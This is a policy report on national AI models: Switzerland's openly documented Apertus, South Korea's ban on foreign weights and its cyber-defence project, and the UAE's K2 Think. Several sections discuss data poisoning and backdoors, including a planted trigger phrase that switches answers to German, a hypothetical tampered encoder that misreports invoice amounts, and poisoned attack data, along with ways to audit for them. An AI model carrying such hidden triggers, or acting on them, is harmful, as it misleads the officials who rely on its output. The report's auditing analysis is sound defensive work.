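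## Switzerland: a model whose training data anyone can inspect

An investigator needs a model's training data to trace a bad answer to the text that caused it, and Switzerland has published nearly all of the data for its own model, Apertus (Latin for "open"). Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the release included the training code, full documentation of the data and copies of the model saved at different points in training, and its licence allows commercial use.

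### What the team trained it on

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training both sizes of the model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text is in languages other than English. Nearly all the ordinary prose comes from Common Crawl, through filtered collections such as FineWeb-2. The team added computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia and translated proceedings of the European Parliament.

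Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version on the day of the crawl. The Swiss team instead looked up the January 2025 files of the sites that contributed the most text, up to a million sites in English and a million in other languages. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest. Sites without a readable file stayed in, and smaller sites that the team never looked up presumably did too.

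The team removed only some personal data. Software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers, but left names, phone numbers and home addresses in place. Other software scored text for toxicity in nine languages, and the team removed the worst 5 per cent in each. Outside English and the 20 other languages with the most text, the team added no quality or toxicity filter beyond the filtering that FineWeb-2's makers had already done. The languages without an added filter include Ukrainian and Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, and an attacker who read the technical report would probably target these languages first.

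The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. Normally, the training software corrects the model's prediction of every token. For Apertus, it skipped about one token in 50, using the 50 tokens before each one to decide whether to skip it. A repeated passage therefore has the same gaps every time, and the model never learns to fill them from memory.

To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, up to 128 times each. The finished models generally recited them no better than passages they had never seen. The 22 exceptions, out of 10,672 passages, all came from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Many copies of these works are online with different line breaks, which moved the gaps and let the models learn the missing tokens. The models could learn a leaked government file in the same way if people had copied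 it in several formats.

### Six million GPU hours

By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make each prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the model and got 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 7 per cent more. The rule leaves out some work, mainly comparing each token with the ones before it.

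Leading developers rarely publish such totals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly 75 times as many as Apertus, and the largest runs have probably grown since. Training Apertus took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds safety duties.

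The main run took around 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and downtime. The team thinks a repeat would realistically need 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours. Nobody seems to have published the cost in money. At $3 per GPU hour, the two figures would come to $18 million and $27 million. EPFL says CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related specialist models, worth over $30 million at that price. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and the telecoms company Swisscom also contributed. The technical report lists about a hundred authors, whose salaries would be extra.

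Most mid-sized states could afford that, but few own a suitable machine. The team trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 NVIDIA chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost over $320 million. Switzerland had bought Alps for science in general, so climate and physics researchers cannot use the hours spent on Apertus. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports some debate over how this computing time is allocated.

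### An audit, step by step

The developers planted text in the training data to study data poisoning, and finding it would be good practice for future auditors. The text includes 50 conversations, each included twice, in which a user asks a question in English followed by a made-up string and the assistant answers in German. It also includes false facts about Pokémon. The developers chose harmless behaviour that later training could easily overwrite, and published all the planted text.

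The trigger may never have worked, since 100 documents were too few in the experiment where 250 were enough. If it did work, an official unaware of it could paste an English letter containing the string into Apertus and get an answer in German.

An auditor would first repeat the question, removing more of the letter each time until only the string was left. This requires only the weights. The auditor would then give the same text to the base model, the version before fine-tuning. If the base model also switches to German, the cause lies in the pretraining data.

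The next step is to search that data for the string, which would find the planted conversations. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search index built on Alps that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens, or 57 per cent, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the text is absent. A country that cares mainly about one language can index only the text in that language. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* describes an earlier trial in which the French text filtered for Apertus came to 515 gigabytes. At the reported speed, indexing it would have taken about 15 hours, even with a poor setup. Even with a complete index, an auditor could easily miss a false claim planted in a hundred different wordings.

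The auditor can then try to find out when the model learned the behaviour. The planted text went into the first two of the larger model's five pretraining stages, the second of which ended after about 8.8 trillion tokens. Copies saved before the model had seen much of this text should answer in English, and some later copies should answer in German. An auditor with 100 saved copies could find the change in about seven tests by testing the middle copy first and halving the range each time. The published code shows which data the model was training on at that point. The behaviour might build up slowly or fade later, which would make the change harder to date.

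None of this proves that the suspect text caused the behaviour. To test that, the auditor would train two small models, one with the text and one without. The Swiss team's small experiments used models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, one such run takes about 1/7,500 of the computing of the full model, or roughly 800 GPU hours. The pair would cost around $5,000. The auditor should repeat them a few times, because two runs on identical data never produce exactly the same model. A small model may also fail to learn something that a large one did, in which case the auditor would wrongly clear the text.

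| Step | With Apertus's full record | With weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the odd answer and isolate the trigger | Possible | Possible |
| Tell pretraining from fine-tuning | Possible | Only if the developer also released the base model |
| Find the text responsible | Possible for exact phrases in the indexed part | Impossible |
| Date the change with saved copies | Possible | Impossible |
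| Retrain a small model without the text | Possible | Impossible |

Because of the same randomness, an outsider cannot rerun Apertus's training and get exactly the same weights, so nobody can prove that the published data is all that went into them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) makes this criticism of open-source models in general and offers a remedy, a small model trained so that every operation is exactly repeatable. Its developers published a copy of the model for every 100 training steps and a tool that lets anyone rerun a single step and check that the result matches to the last bit. No one seems to have done this for a model as large as Apertus.

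### Does openness make the model safer?

The audit above began because somebody happened to notice a strange answer. Being able to inspect the training data would not have helped anyone find the trigger beforehand, because nobody can read 15 trillion tokens.

Publication also helps attackers. The team released its toxicity classifiers, so an attacker can test a draft against them and rewrite it until it passes. The team published the filters after training the first Apertus, so this could not affect that model, but it could affect version 2.0, which the developers plan to release in 2027. The added harm is limited, though, because many developers use the same public FineWeb collections, and an attacker could already study much of the filtering there.

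Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Apertus researchers agreed to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. If they train on this feedback, it will need monitoring too, because some of those users may be hostile.

The model also relies on foreign technology. NVIDIA made the chips and the basic training software, and the American company HPE built the supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) lists staff of both companies as co-authors. The US government could not easily stop the chips already running in Lugano, but it could delay repairs or the next machine. The tokenizer is a slightly modified version of one from the French company Mistral.

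The oddest foreign contribution to Apertus came in fine-tuning, from Qwen3-32B, a model made by China's Alibaba. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles based on the country's constitutional values, such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with them. To train Apertus on controversial subjects, the team then used Qwen to score thousands of answers against the charter, from 1 to 9. Tests have found official Chinese positions in Qwen models, so a Chinese slant could have influenced Qwen's scores for answers about Taiwan, for example.

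This is a good argument for openness, because anyone can see the problem and check it. A critic could use the published prompts to have another model mark the same answers, then compare the marks. If a closed model's developer had made the same choice, customers would probably never have found out.

The newest release adds a modest practical protection. Users have to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus 1.5, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says the developers can use this channel to send updates to the people running the model. The developers could therefore warn them about a flaw, which is hard to do with an ordinary download because nobody knows who has a copy.

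I think full records of a model's training data improve security mainly after something has gone wrong, by making the model much easier to investigate and repair. They do little to prevent the problem. A ministry that would never investigate gains nothing from the records unless somebody else investigates.

### Who has looked so far

No independent team appears to have published a security audit of Apertus based on its full training record by early December 2026. The closest work is the search index, but the technical report lists it among the project's own publications.

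Outsiders have made more limited checks. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue that rates how open AI models are, found weights from many stages of training, training code and well-documented data. That confirms that the material exists, but not what is in it. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial models. Such biases show up in a model's answers, so testers could have found them in a closed model too.

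AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for one version of SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that it valued knowing exactly what data the developers had used. That is a sensible reason to choose the model, but knowing which data was used is not the same as auditing it. A full audit would take months of skilled work, and nobody is currently paid to do one.

### Translating Ticino's files

The best-documented government use is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose officials handle documents in languages including German, Romanian and Ukrainian. Officials can use online translators such as DeepL only after removing confidential details by hand. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus for translation, and the canton runs it in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes plans for a first test with about 100 employees.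 The migration office has the most to gain because it handles personal papers in many languages.

In Artificialy's own tests, the small Apertus scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent afterwards, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 91.4 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Apertus, because the company reports no score for a fine-tuned Llama. Still, the result shows that a small open model can do this job well with some local fine-tuning.

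Openness was another reason for the switch. The tool had previously used a Mistral model whose training data is secret. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, said Apertus uses data that was "released for AI training". That description is too generous, because the developers used public text unless its owner had opted out, and most owners were never asked.

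Others besides Ticino use the model. The project's community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments. Swissinfo reports more than four million downloads, though downloads are a poor measure of use.

### How good is it?

The technical report compares Apertus with open models from 2024 and 2025. These scores are percentages for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The coding test counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works.

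| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Swiss knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B (American, fully open) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 69.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 95.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.1 | 89.3 | 71.0 |

Apertus generally trails the open-weight models, even on questions about Switzerland. The team collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss court rulings, parliamentary debates and other local text, but left them out of pretraining to keep the model neutral. Apertus did beat Llama at translating Romansh, a task closer to the purpose of a national model.

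Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rivals had extra training by trial and error, which helps with mathematics and code. That cannot fully explain the gap, because Apertus scored 65.2 on general knowledge before any fine-tuning and Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9, although Meta used a similar amount of computing for a model of the same size. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that giving up some data reduces performance.

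Inexperience probably played a part as well. The larger Apertus was only slightly better than the smaller one, and the team suspects it set the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) too low. It had no time to test other values at full scale. This supports the argument that countries learn to train models by training them, but it also shows that inexperience can make a country's first model weaker.

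The technical report does not compare the model with the best closed models. Federico Magnolfi, head of language processing at Artificialy, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the leading American models when it came out.

Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 and was still the latest version on the Swiss AI Initiative's website in late November. It can process images, has an optional reasoning mode and follows instructions better. Its developers also released 16 compact models for cheaper machines. Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, according to Liip, a Zurich software agency. Liip tried it in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. The answers improved, but Apertus was still worse than commercial models at staying within what its sources support. In September Liip told Swissinfo that it had not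 yet used Apertus for clients. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

This level seems to be enough for translation, because an official who reads both languages can catch mistakes by comparing the result with the original. It is probably also enough for sorting letters, searching archives and drafting routine replies, provided that someone checks the output.

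Summarising the finance ministry's tax file is a harder case, because unsupported statements can do harm there and the official who relies on a summary has usually not read the file. The first version of Apertus was also weak on long files. It scored 82 on a test with about 24,000 words of text, while Llama 3.3 scored 94. A ministry should test version 1.5 on its own files before trusting it with this work.

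Apertus would be a poor choice for writing complex software or searching government systems for flaws. It also needs safeguards against misuse. It complied with 32 per cent of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 49 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 11 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B. The team decided not to train it to resist jailbreaks, because anyone can remove such training from open weights. Each operator has to install filters instead.

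### Sharing the cost across Europe

Switzerland kept the project small and national, with two universities and one computing centre in charge. OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025, spreads the work over 20 universities, companies and computing centres in several countries, coordinated from Charles University in Prague. It aims to build fully open models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. This does not cover computing time, which comes from supercomputers that European countries already share. The budget works out to about €1.4 million for each of the 27 member states, far less than any of them would spend alone.

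Each government would have less control over a shared model. One that wanted more text in its own language, stricter filters or an earlier release would have to persuade the other partners. None could add confidential files to the shared data, but each could still fine-tune the finished model at home, as Ticino did. Engineers from one country would also have a reason to check the data that another had supplied.

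Sharing the work of building a model across countries need not make the model worse. EuroLLM, an earlier project by institutions in several European countries, produced a preview model with 22 billion weights. It averaged 53.0 in the Swiss team's coding and mathematics tests, while Apertus, with more than three times as many weights, averaged 54.4.

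## South Korea: a rule against foreign weights in state-funded models

Switzerland's developers used Alibaba's Qwen to grade answers for Apertus, and they published what they had done. South Korea's science ministry was stricter. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, the AI arm of the web portal Naver, from a state contest because its model contained parts of Qwen, and the ministry required teams to train every weight themselves. As a security measure, this rule blocks only some of the ways a foreign developer can influence a model.

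### A contest with knockout rounds

The ministry launched the contest in June 2025. It wanted a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models and that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 consortia applied. The ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027.

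For the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips from two of the five teams, SK Telecom and Naver, and gave it to the other three. It also spent about $45 million on data for all five teams. The data was mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, and outsiders could not easily poison it. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget for the project at about $350 million.

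Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, a panel of ten outside specialists for 35, and users for 25. The specialists read each team's technical report and training logs. The users, 49 people who work with AI, including start-up founders, tried websites built on the models. LG AI Research won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

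### Naver's borrowed encoders

Naver's model accepted pictures and sound as well as text. A language model cannot process a picture directly, so developers add an encoder, a separate neural network that turns the picture, such as a scanned letter, into lists of numbers. The language model receives only these numbers and processes them much as it does the words of a question.

Naver had taken its video and audio encoders from the Qwen family and left their weights unchanged. The ministry accepted that the licence allowed this, but it required teams that used open-source components to reset the weights to random numbers, retrain them on data the teams had obtained themselves, and be able to prove it. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said Naver had used the weights as they were.

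Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed ones played a minor part. According to Kan and colleagues, it also said it could replace the borrowed encoders at any time. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. The two sides disagree about how clear the rule was. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled what teams could borrow only after the teams had submitted their models. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu said the guidelines contained examples and that, as far as he knew, Naver never asked.

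Scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI. Both companies declined to try again, and the ministry eventually gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

Two of the surviving teams had also drawn criticism, Upstage from evaluators for not citing open-source models and SK Telecom on similar grounds. In Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), a ministry official says the evaluators considered these complaints in their scoring but did not treat them as grounds for disqualification. The lighter penalty makes sense if the complaints concerned only credit and code, because a missing citation may break a licence but cannot hide a backdoor. The ministry promised more detailed guidance on what "from scratch" means, perhaps with graded scoring instead of pass or fail.

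### Four kinds of borrowing

The argument over Naver mixed up several practices that carry very different risks.

| What a team borrows | What could come with it | How a state can check | The ministry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Backdoors, political slant and anything else from the original training | Unaltered copies are easy to spot, hidden behaviour is not | Banned |
| Architecture | Weaknesses in the design, but nothing learned | Engineers can read the design | Tolerated in practice |
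| Code | Bugs, or instructions that steal data or interfere with training | Ordinary code review, which is slow for large programs | Allowed if the team respects the licence |
| Another model's outputs | The other model's opinions, refusals and mistakes | Very hard, because the text resembles any other text | Unclear |

Weights are the most dangerous thing to borrow, because hidden behaviour in them can survive further training, as the Singaporean case showed. But unaltered copies are easy to detect. Networks that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, so an inspector can quickly find a match by comparing a team's files with public models.

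An architecture is the plan of a network, including how many layers it has and how they connect. A team that copies the plan and starts from random weights gets none of the original model's learned behaviour. A malicious designer could in principle build a trap into the plan, but it is short enough for a few engineers to study closely. The ministry's definition of an independent model calls for a self-developed architecture, but Kan and colleagues say the ministry decided to allow foreign ones.

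Borrowed code poses a familiar security risk, much like the one a bank faces when it installs foreign software. A malicious training program could send data out of the laboratory or alter the weights without anyone noticing. Every team in the contest relies on a good deal of foreign code, because the NVIDIA chips they use come with NVIDIA's software.

Training on another model's outputs is harder to judge. A team can start from random weights, as the rule requires, and still pass on Qwen's political slant by training its model on Qwen's answers. A backdoor is less likely to spread this way, because ordinary answers would rarely include the trigger. The ministry wants teams to secure their data independently, but it is unclear whether text written by a foreign model would count as independently secured.

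### How dangerous is one borrowed encoder?

Naver had a reasonable case, because Alibaba could not recall encoders that Naver had already downloaded, and the model would not use them to answer a text-only question. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University quoted by Digital Today, argues that the right to modify and run the model independently is what matters, and he sees no need to insist on training from scratch if a team has that right.

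Naver could also have tested the borrowed encoder against its own, if its own was ready, by running 10,000 scanned forms through both and examining every form on which the model's answers differed. Swapping the encoders permanently would have taken more work than the word "replaceable" suggests. The language model had learned to interpret the numbers that Qwen's encoders produce, so Naver would probably have had to retrain the connection between the new encoder and the language model and repeat its tests, though that is much less work than training a new language model.

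The case against Naver is that even a small component can control what the rest of the model receives. A tampered encoder could react to a faint pattern printed on an invoice and pass a total of 9 million won to the language model as 900,000. The model would then write a fluent summary with the wrong amount. An audit of the language model's own weights would find nothing, because the fault would be in the encoder. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that the contest was meant to produce AI for core national infrastructure, so the ministry could hardly pass a team involved in a dispute over foreign models.

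Disqualifying Naver is easier to defend as a way to keep the contest fair than as a security measure. Other teams had paid to train every part of their models themselves, and if the ministry had accepted one small foreign component, it would have had to decide how large the next one could be. The ministry did not accuse Alibaba of tampering with anything, and if security had been its only concern, it could have given Naver two months to replace the encoders and prove that it had done so.

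The rule has a security benefit beyond keeping out foreign weights. A team that trains every part of its model has a complete record of the training, and the specialists who read the training logs could question its engineers about anything odd. With Qwen's encoders, the specialists could have examined only the finished weights.

The rule does not protect a team against poisoned text from the public web or reduce dependence on NVIDIA, though the evaluators gave Upstage credit for using chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI. It also covers only state-funded models. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, wrote in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, as Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*. A factory that runs Qwen on its own servers has far more unexamined Chinese weights than Naver's model did.

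### The second round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage to the third stage and eliminated Motif. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The table takes its Korean scores from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, and its foreign scores from Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

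| Model or team | Index score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 63 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | 61 | 97% |
| Motif | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% |

The ministry calculated that a team needed more than 57 points to meet the 95 per cent target, although 95 per cent of the top score would be almost 60. Motif came closest to the target but finished last overall because it ranked last with both the specialists and the users. Only 4 points separated first and fourth place on benchmarks, 2.4 with the specialists and 5 with the users, who now included 185 members of the public.

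Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Kan and colleagues also found the result baffling, partly because the users knew whose model they were testing and may have favoured famous names. Some people had suspected teams of tuning their models to the benchmarks, but Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry said Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable than the others. The contest was supposed to close a technical gap, yet it dropped the team that had closed most of it, although it is fair to reward usability in a model for public offices.

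Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for Motif's model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million, including experiments, slightly less than the estimate for Apertus's main training run alone. They rank Motif 3 as the best open model from outside China, ahead of NVIDIA's largest Nemotron. A small team can therefore train a respectable model without foreign weights for less than the price of a fighter jet, though few engineers can do it.

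Each of the three remaining teams was to get about 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips for six months. The ministry values this at 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) puts spending on the contest at about 200 billion won by late September.

### A larger programme aimed at the frontier

By then the ministry doubted that the contest could reach its original goal. Ryu said companies and experts agreed that Korea could not catch up by dividing chips among competing teams. In October he announced a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which private investors must match. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. The 3.9 trillion won comes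 to about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers and other equipment too.

In an interview session reported in Ahn's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and set a lower goal, a model close to China's best open ones. Korea would therefore spend billions of dollars to approach models that anyone can download free. The money could still be well spent, because Korea would know how its model had been trained and could keep improving it if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

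The programme would also deepen Korea's dependence on one American supplier of AI chips. The country makes much of the world's advanced memory but has no large-scale producer of leading AI chips, and Kan and colleagues point out that spending more would not guarantee access to the newest ones. A state that builds its model without foreign weights could still have to wait for Washington to approve its next chip shipment.

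The original contest continues, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. The ministry had not named the two finalists by early December 2026. Nam reported that it would choose them by the end of the year, but *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives February 2027, which fits the ministry's other plans. The finalists can join the frontier programme or develop their existing models for industry.

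Bae told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work directly to those two companies. It changed its mind because giving each company more than 10,000 chips, instead of about 1,000, could have looked like favouritism, as Seo (2026) explains in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry now plans to hold an open call once parliament passes the 2027 budget. President Lee Jae Myung included the money in the budget he presented in November, according to Stan (2026) in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

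Lee Seong-yeob, who had found Naver's disqualification predictable, doubts that Korea needs both programmes. If the new one produces a better model, he expects companies and public bodies to use it and ignore the contest's winners. His argument is plausible for general-purpose models, but smaller models for a shipyard or a tax office could remain useful because they are cheaper to run and easier to keep on local machines.

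### A cybersecurity model after the American cut-off

In July 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned to foreign customers, Bae announced a Korean model for cyber defence and promised it "within this year" (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Developers would build it by training existing Korean models on security data.

The schedule slipped within a week. The ministry's call for bids set the final evaluation for July 2027 and offered 256 B200 chips for ten months, worth 20 to 30 billion won (Bang, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*). In September the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, which it had disqualified eight months earlier, over one led by SK Telecom. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) lists broad partnerships and technical ability among the reasons.

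Naver now intends to train its model without any existing checkpoint. Its executives describe the plan in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (Jang, 2026). The company is committing 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, so the state supplies only about one chip in 18. Naver aims to have a model with roughly 300 billion weights ready for an interim evaluation in February 2027.

The consortium will develop two models together. LG AI Research's model will look for flaws and devise attacks, while Naver's will try to detect and block those attacks. The teams will then repeat the exercise so that each model improves against the other. They have collected about 830 terabytes of raw security data, including internet addresses used in real attacks and records of how malware behaved inside networks. They also want to record how human specialists solve problems, including their failed attempts,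 because such records are rarely online.

Attackers wrote the malware in this data and generated much of the traffic. An intelligence service that expected Korea to train on its attacks could plant misleading patterns in them, for example by giving harmful programs a feature that the model would learn to treat as a sign of safety. The consortium plans to clean and filter the data, but it would have to look specifically for this kind of poisoning.

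The project does not appear to have produced a model by early December 2026. So far, Korea has a consortium, chips, a large store of data and a plan.

### Can a weaker model defend a country?

Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, wants the government to decide on its goal. If it wants a world-class cybersecurity AI, he says, the ministry should not restrict developers to particular Korean models. Park (2026), in *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, adds that the finished product's performance, including how many false alarms it raises, needs to be tested against commercial models under identical conditions.

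LG's target supports Kim's concern. Its attack model is meant to perform at least 80 per cent as well as GLM 5.3, an open model from China's Zhipu, on CyberGym, a test that uses flaws in real software. If LG only just meets this target, an attacker could still download a better model than LG's.

Sung Nak-ho, who leads Naver Cloud's AI development, replies that a much smaller model can match a large one in a narrow field if its developers concentrate data and computing there. He is willing to give up some ability in science and mathematics in exchange. He may be right about routine work such as sorting alerts, where local data helps a lot. Specialisation will probably help less with finding an unknown flaw in a complicated program, which depends more on general reasoning and coding skill.

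Defenders also have advantages that make up for some of the difference. A power company can give its model the source code, the network plan and years of logs, while an attacker usually has to discover these from outside. The operator of Korea's nuclear plants, a member of the consortium, can let a model on its own machines read logs that it would never send to an American service. For those logs, a weaker domestic model is more useful than a frontier model the operator is not allowed to use. Korean security firms also struggle to get the early access to frontier models that large foreign competitors have.

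The weakness is that attackers may find new flaws first. If an attacker's model finds a flaw in March and the Korean one finds it in June, systems are exposed for three months. Where officials can get access to frontier models, they should use them for public or less sensitive code. They could also run GLM or Kimi on isolated machines to search for flaws. A backdoored model might be built to overlook a flaw, but engineers can easily check every flaw it does report, and it could not send the code abroad without a network connection. A strict ban on foreign weights would rule out using GLM or Kimi this way.

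The ministry wants the finished model to spread through the Korean security industry as open source, but anyone could then use the attack half, or practise against the defence half until an attack got through. Publishing the attack half would add little danger if GLM 5.3 remained stronger. If LG beats its target by a wide margin, the ministry will have a much better reason to keep the attack half private.

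## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: own models on American chips

The United Arab Emirates replaced a Chinese base model with its own, the kind of change that South Korea demanded of Naver, but on a much larger scale. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, built on K2-V2, a base model the university had trained itself. The developers call K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", but they trained it on NVIDIA chips, and the US government decides who in the Gulf may buy more.

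### From Qwen to an Emirati base

K2 Think is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on worked solutions, then training it by trial and error on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a computer could check. When a user asked a question, an outside model first wrote a plan. K2 Think then made three attempts, and an outside model picked the best.

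For V2, the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) replaced the Qwen weights with its own. *K2-V2* (2025), the base model's technical report, describes pretraining 70 billion weights from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, followed by another 2.7 trillion with more mathematics, reasoning and long documents. By the six-operations rule, that comes to about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, close to the total for Apertus. IFM also trained its own tokenizer for English and Arabic.

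With the first version, IFM could publish its own weights and code but not the text Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen. With V2, it also published the pretraining data and copies of the base model from different stages of training. The table combines results from Cheng and colleagues with those from IFM's model card, *K2-Think-V2*. All scores are percentages.

| Test | K2 Think alone | K2 Think with a plan and three attempts | K2 Think V2 |
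|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 77.72 | 81.24 | 90.42 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.46 | 73.75 | 84.79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | Not reported | 71.08 | 72.98 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Not reported | 9.95 | 9.5 |

The UAE's models did not get worse at mathematics after it gave up Qwen. But V2 has more than twice as many weights as the first version, which makes it more expensive to run, and its recommended settings allow answers about twice as long as those in the first version's tests.

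The base models are a better guide to the performance the UAE gave up. Before fine-tuning, K2-V2 scored 75.2 on general knowledge, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, scored 86.1. In Arabic, the scores were 65.5 and 74.1. The Emirati model was weaker than the Chinese one even in Arabic, perhaps because the main Arabic collection made up only about 2 per cent of its pretraining mix.

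MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) also reports that the rate of invented answers in one outside test fell from 89 per cent for K2-V2 to 52 per cent for K2 Think V2. This difference measures the effect of the last stage of training, not of the switch from Qwen.

### What "fully sovereign" means

MBZUAI describes V2 as sovereign from pretraining to the final stage, "using only IFM-curated data". IFM chose the data, but other companies' models generated much of it.

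During pretraining, IFM used a small model from France's Mistral to write questions and answers about web pages, and added them to the end of each page. These pages made up about 16 per cent of the pretraining data. In the next stage, IFM collected more than 250 million mathematical problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solve them. It also added an NVIDIA dataset with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and used two Qwen models to write examples of more than 100 styles of reasoning.

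GPT-OSS rewrote most of the answers used to fine-tune K2, and the developers had to filter out phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT". They even used foreign models to create the examples that teach K2 who made it. Qwen2.5 helped write about 3,000 questions, and GPT-OSS answered them.

This borrowed text probably accounts for much of the model's mathematical skill. K2-V2 solved none of the AIME 2025 problems before the stage with the worked solutions and 46.9 per cent of them afterwards.

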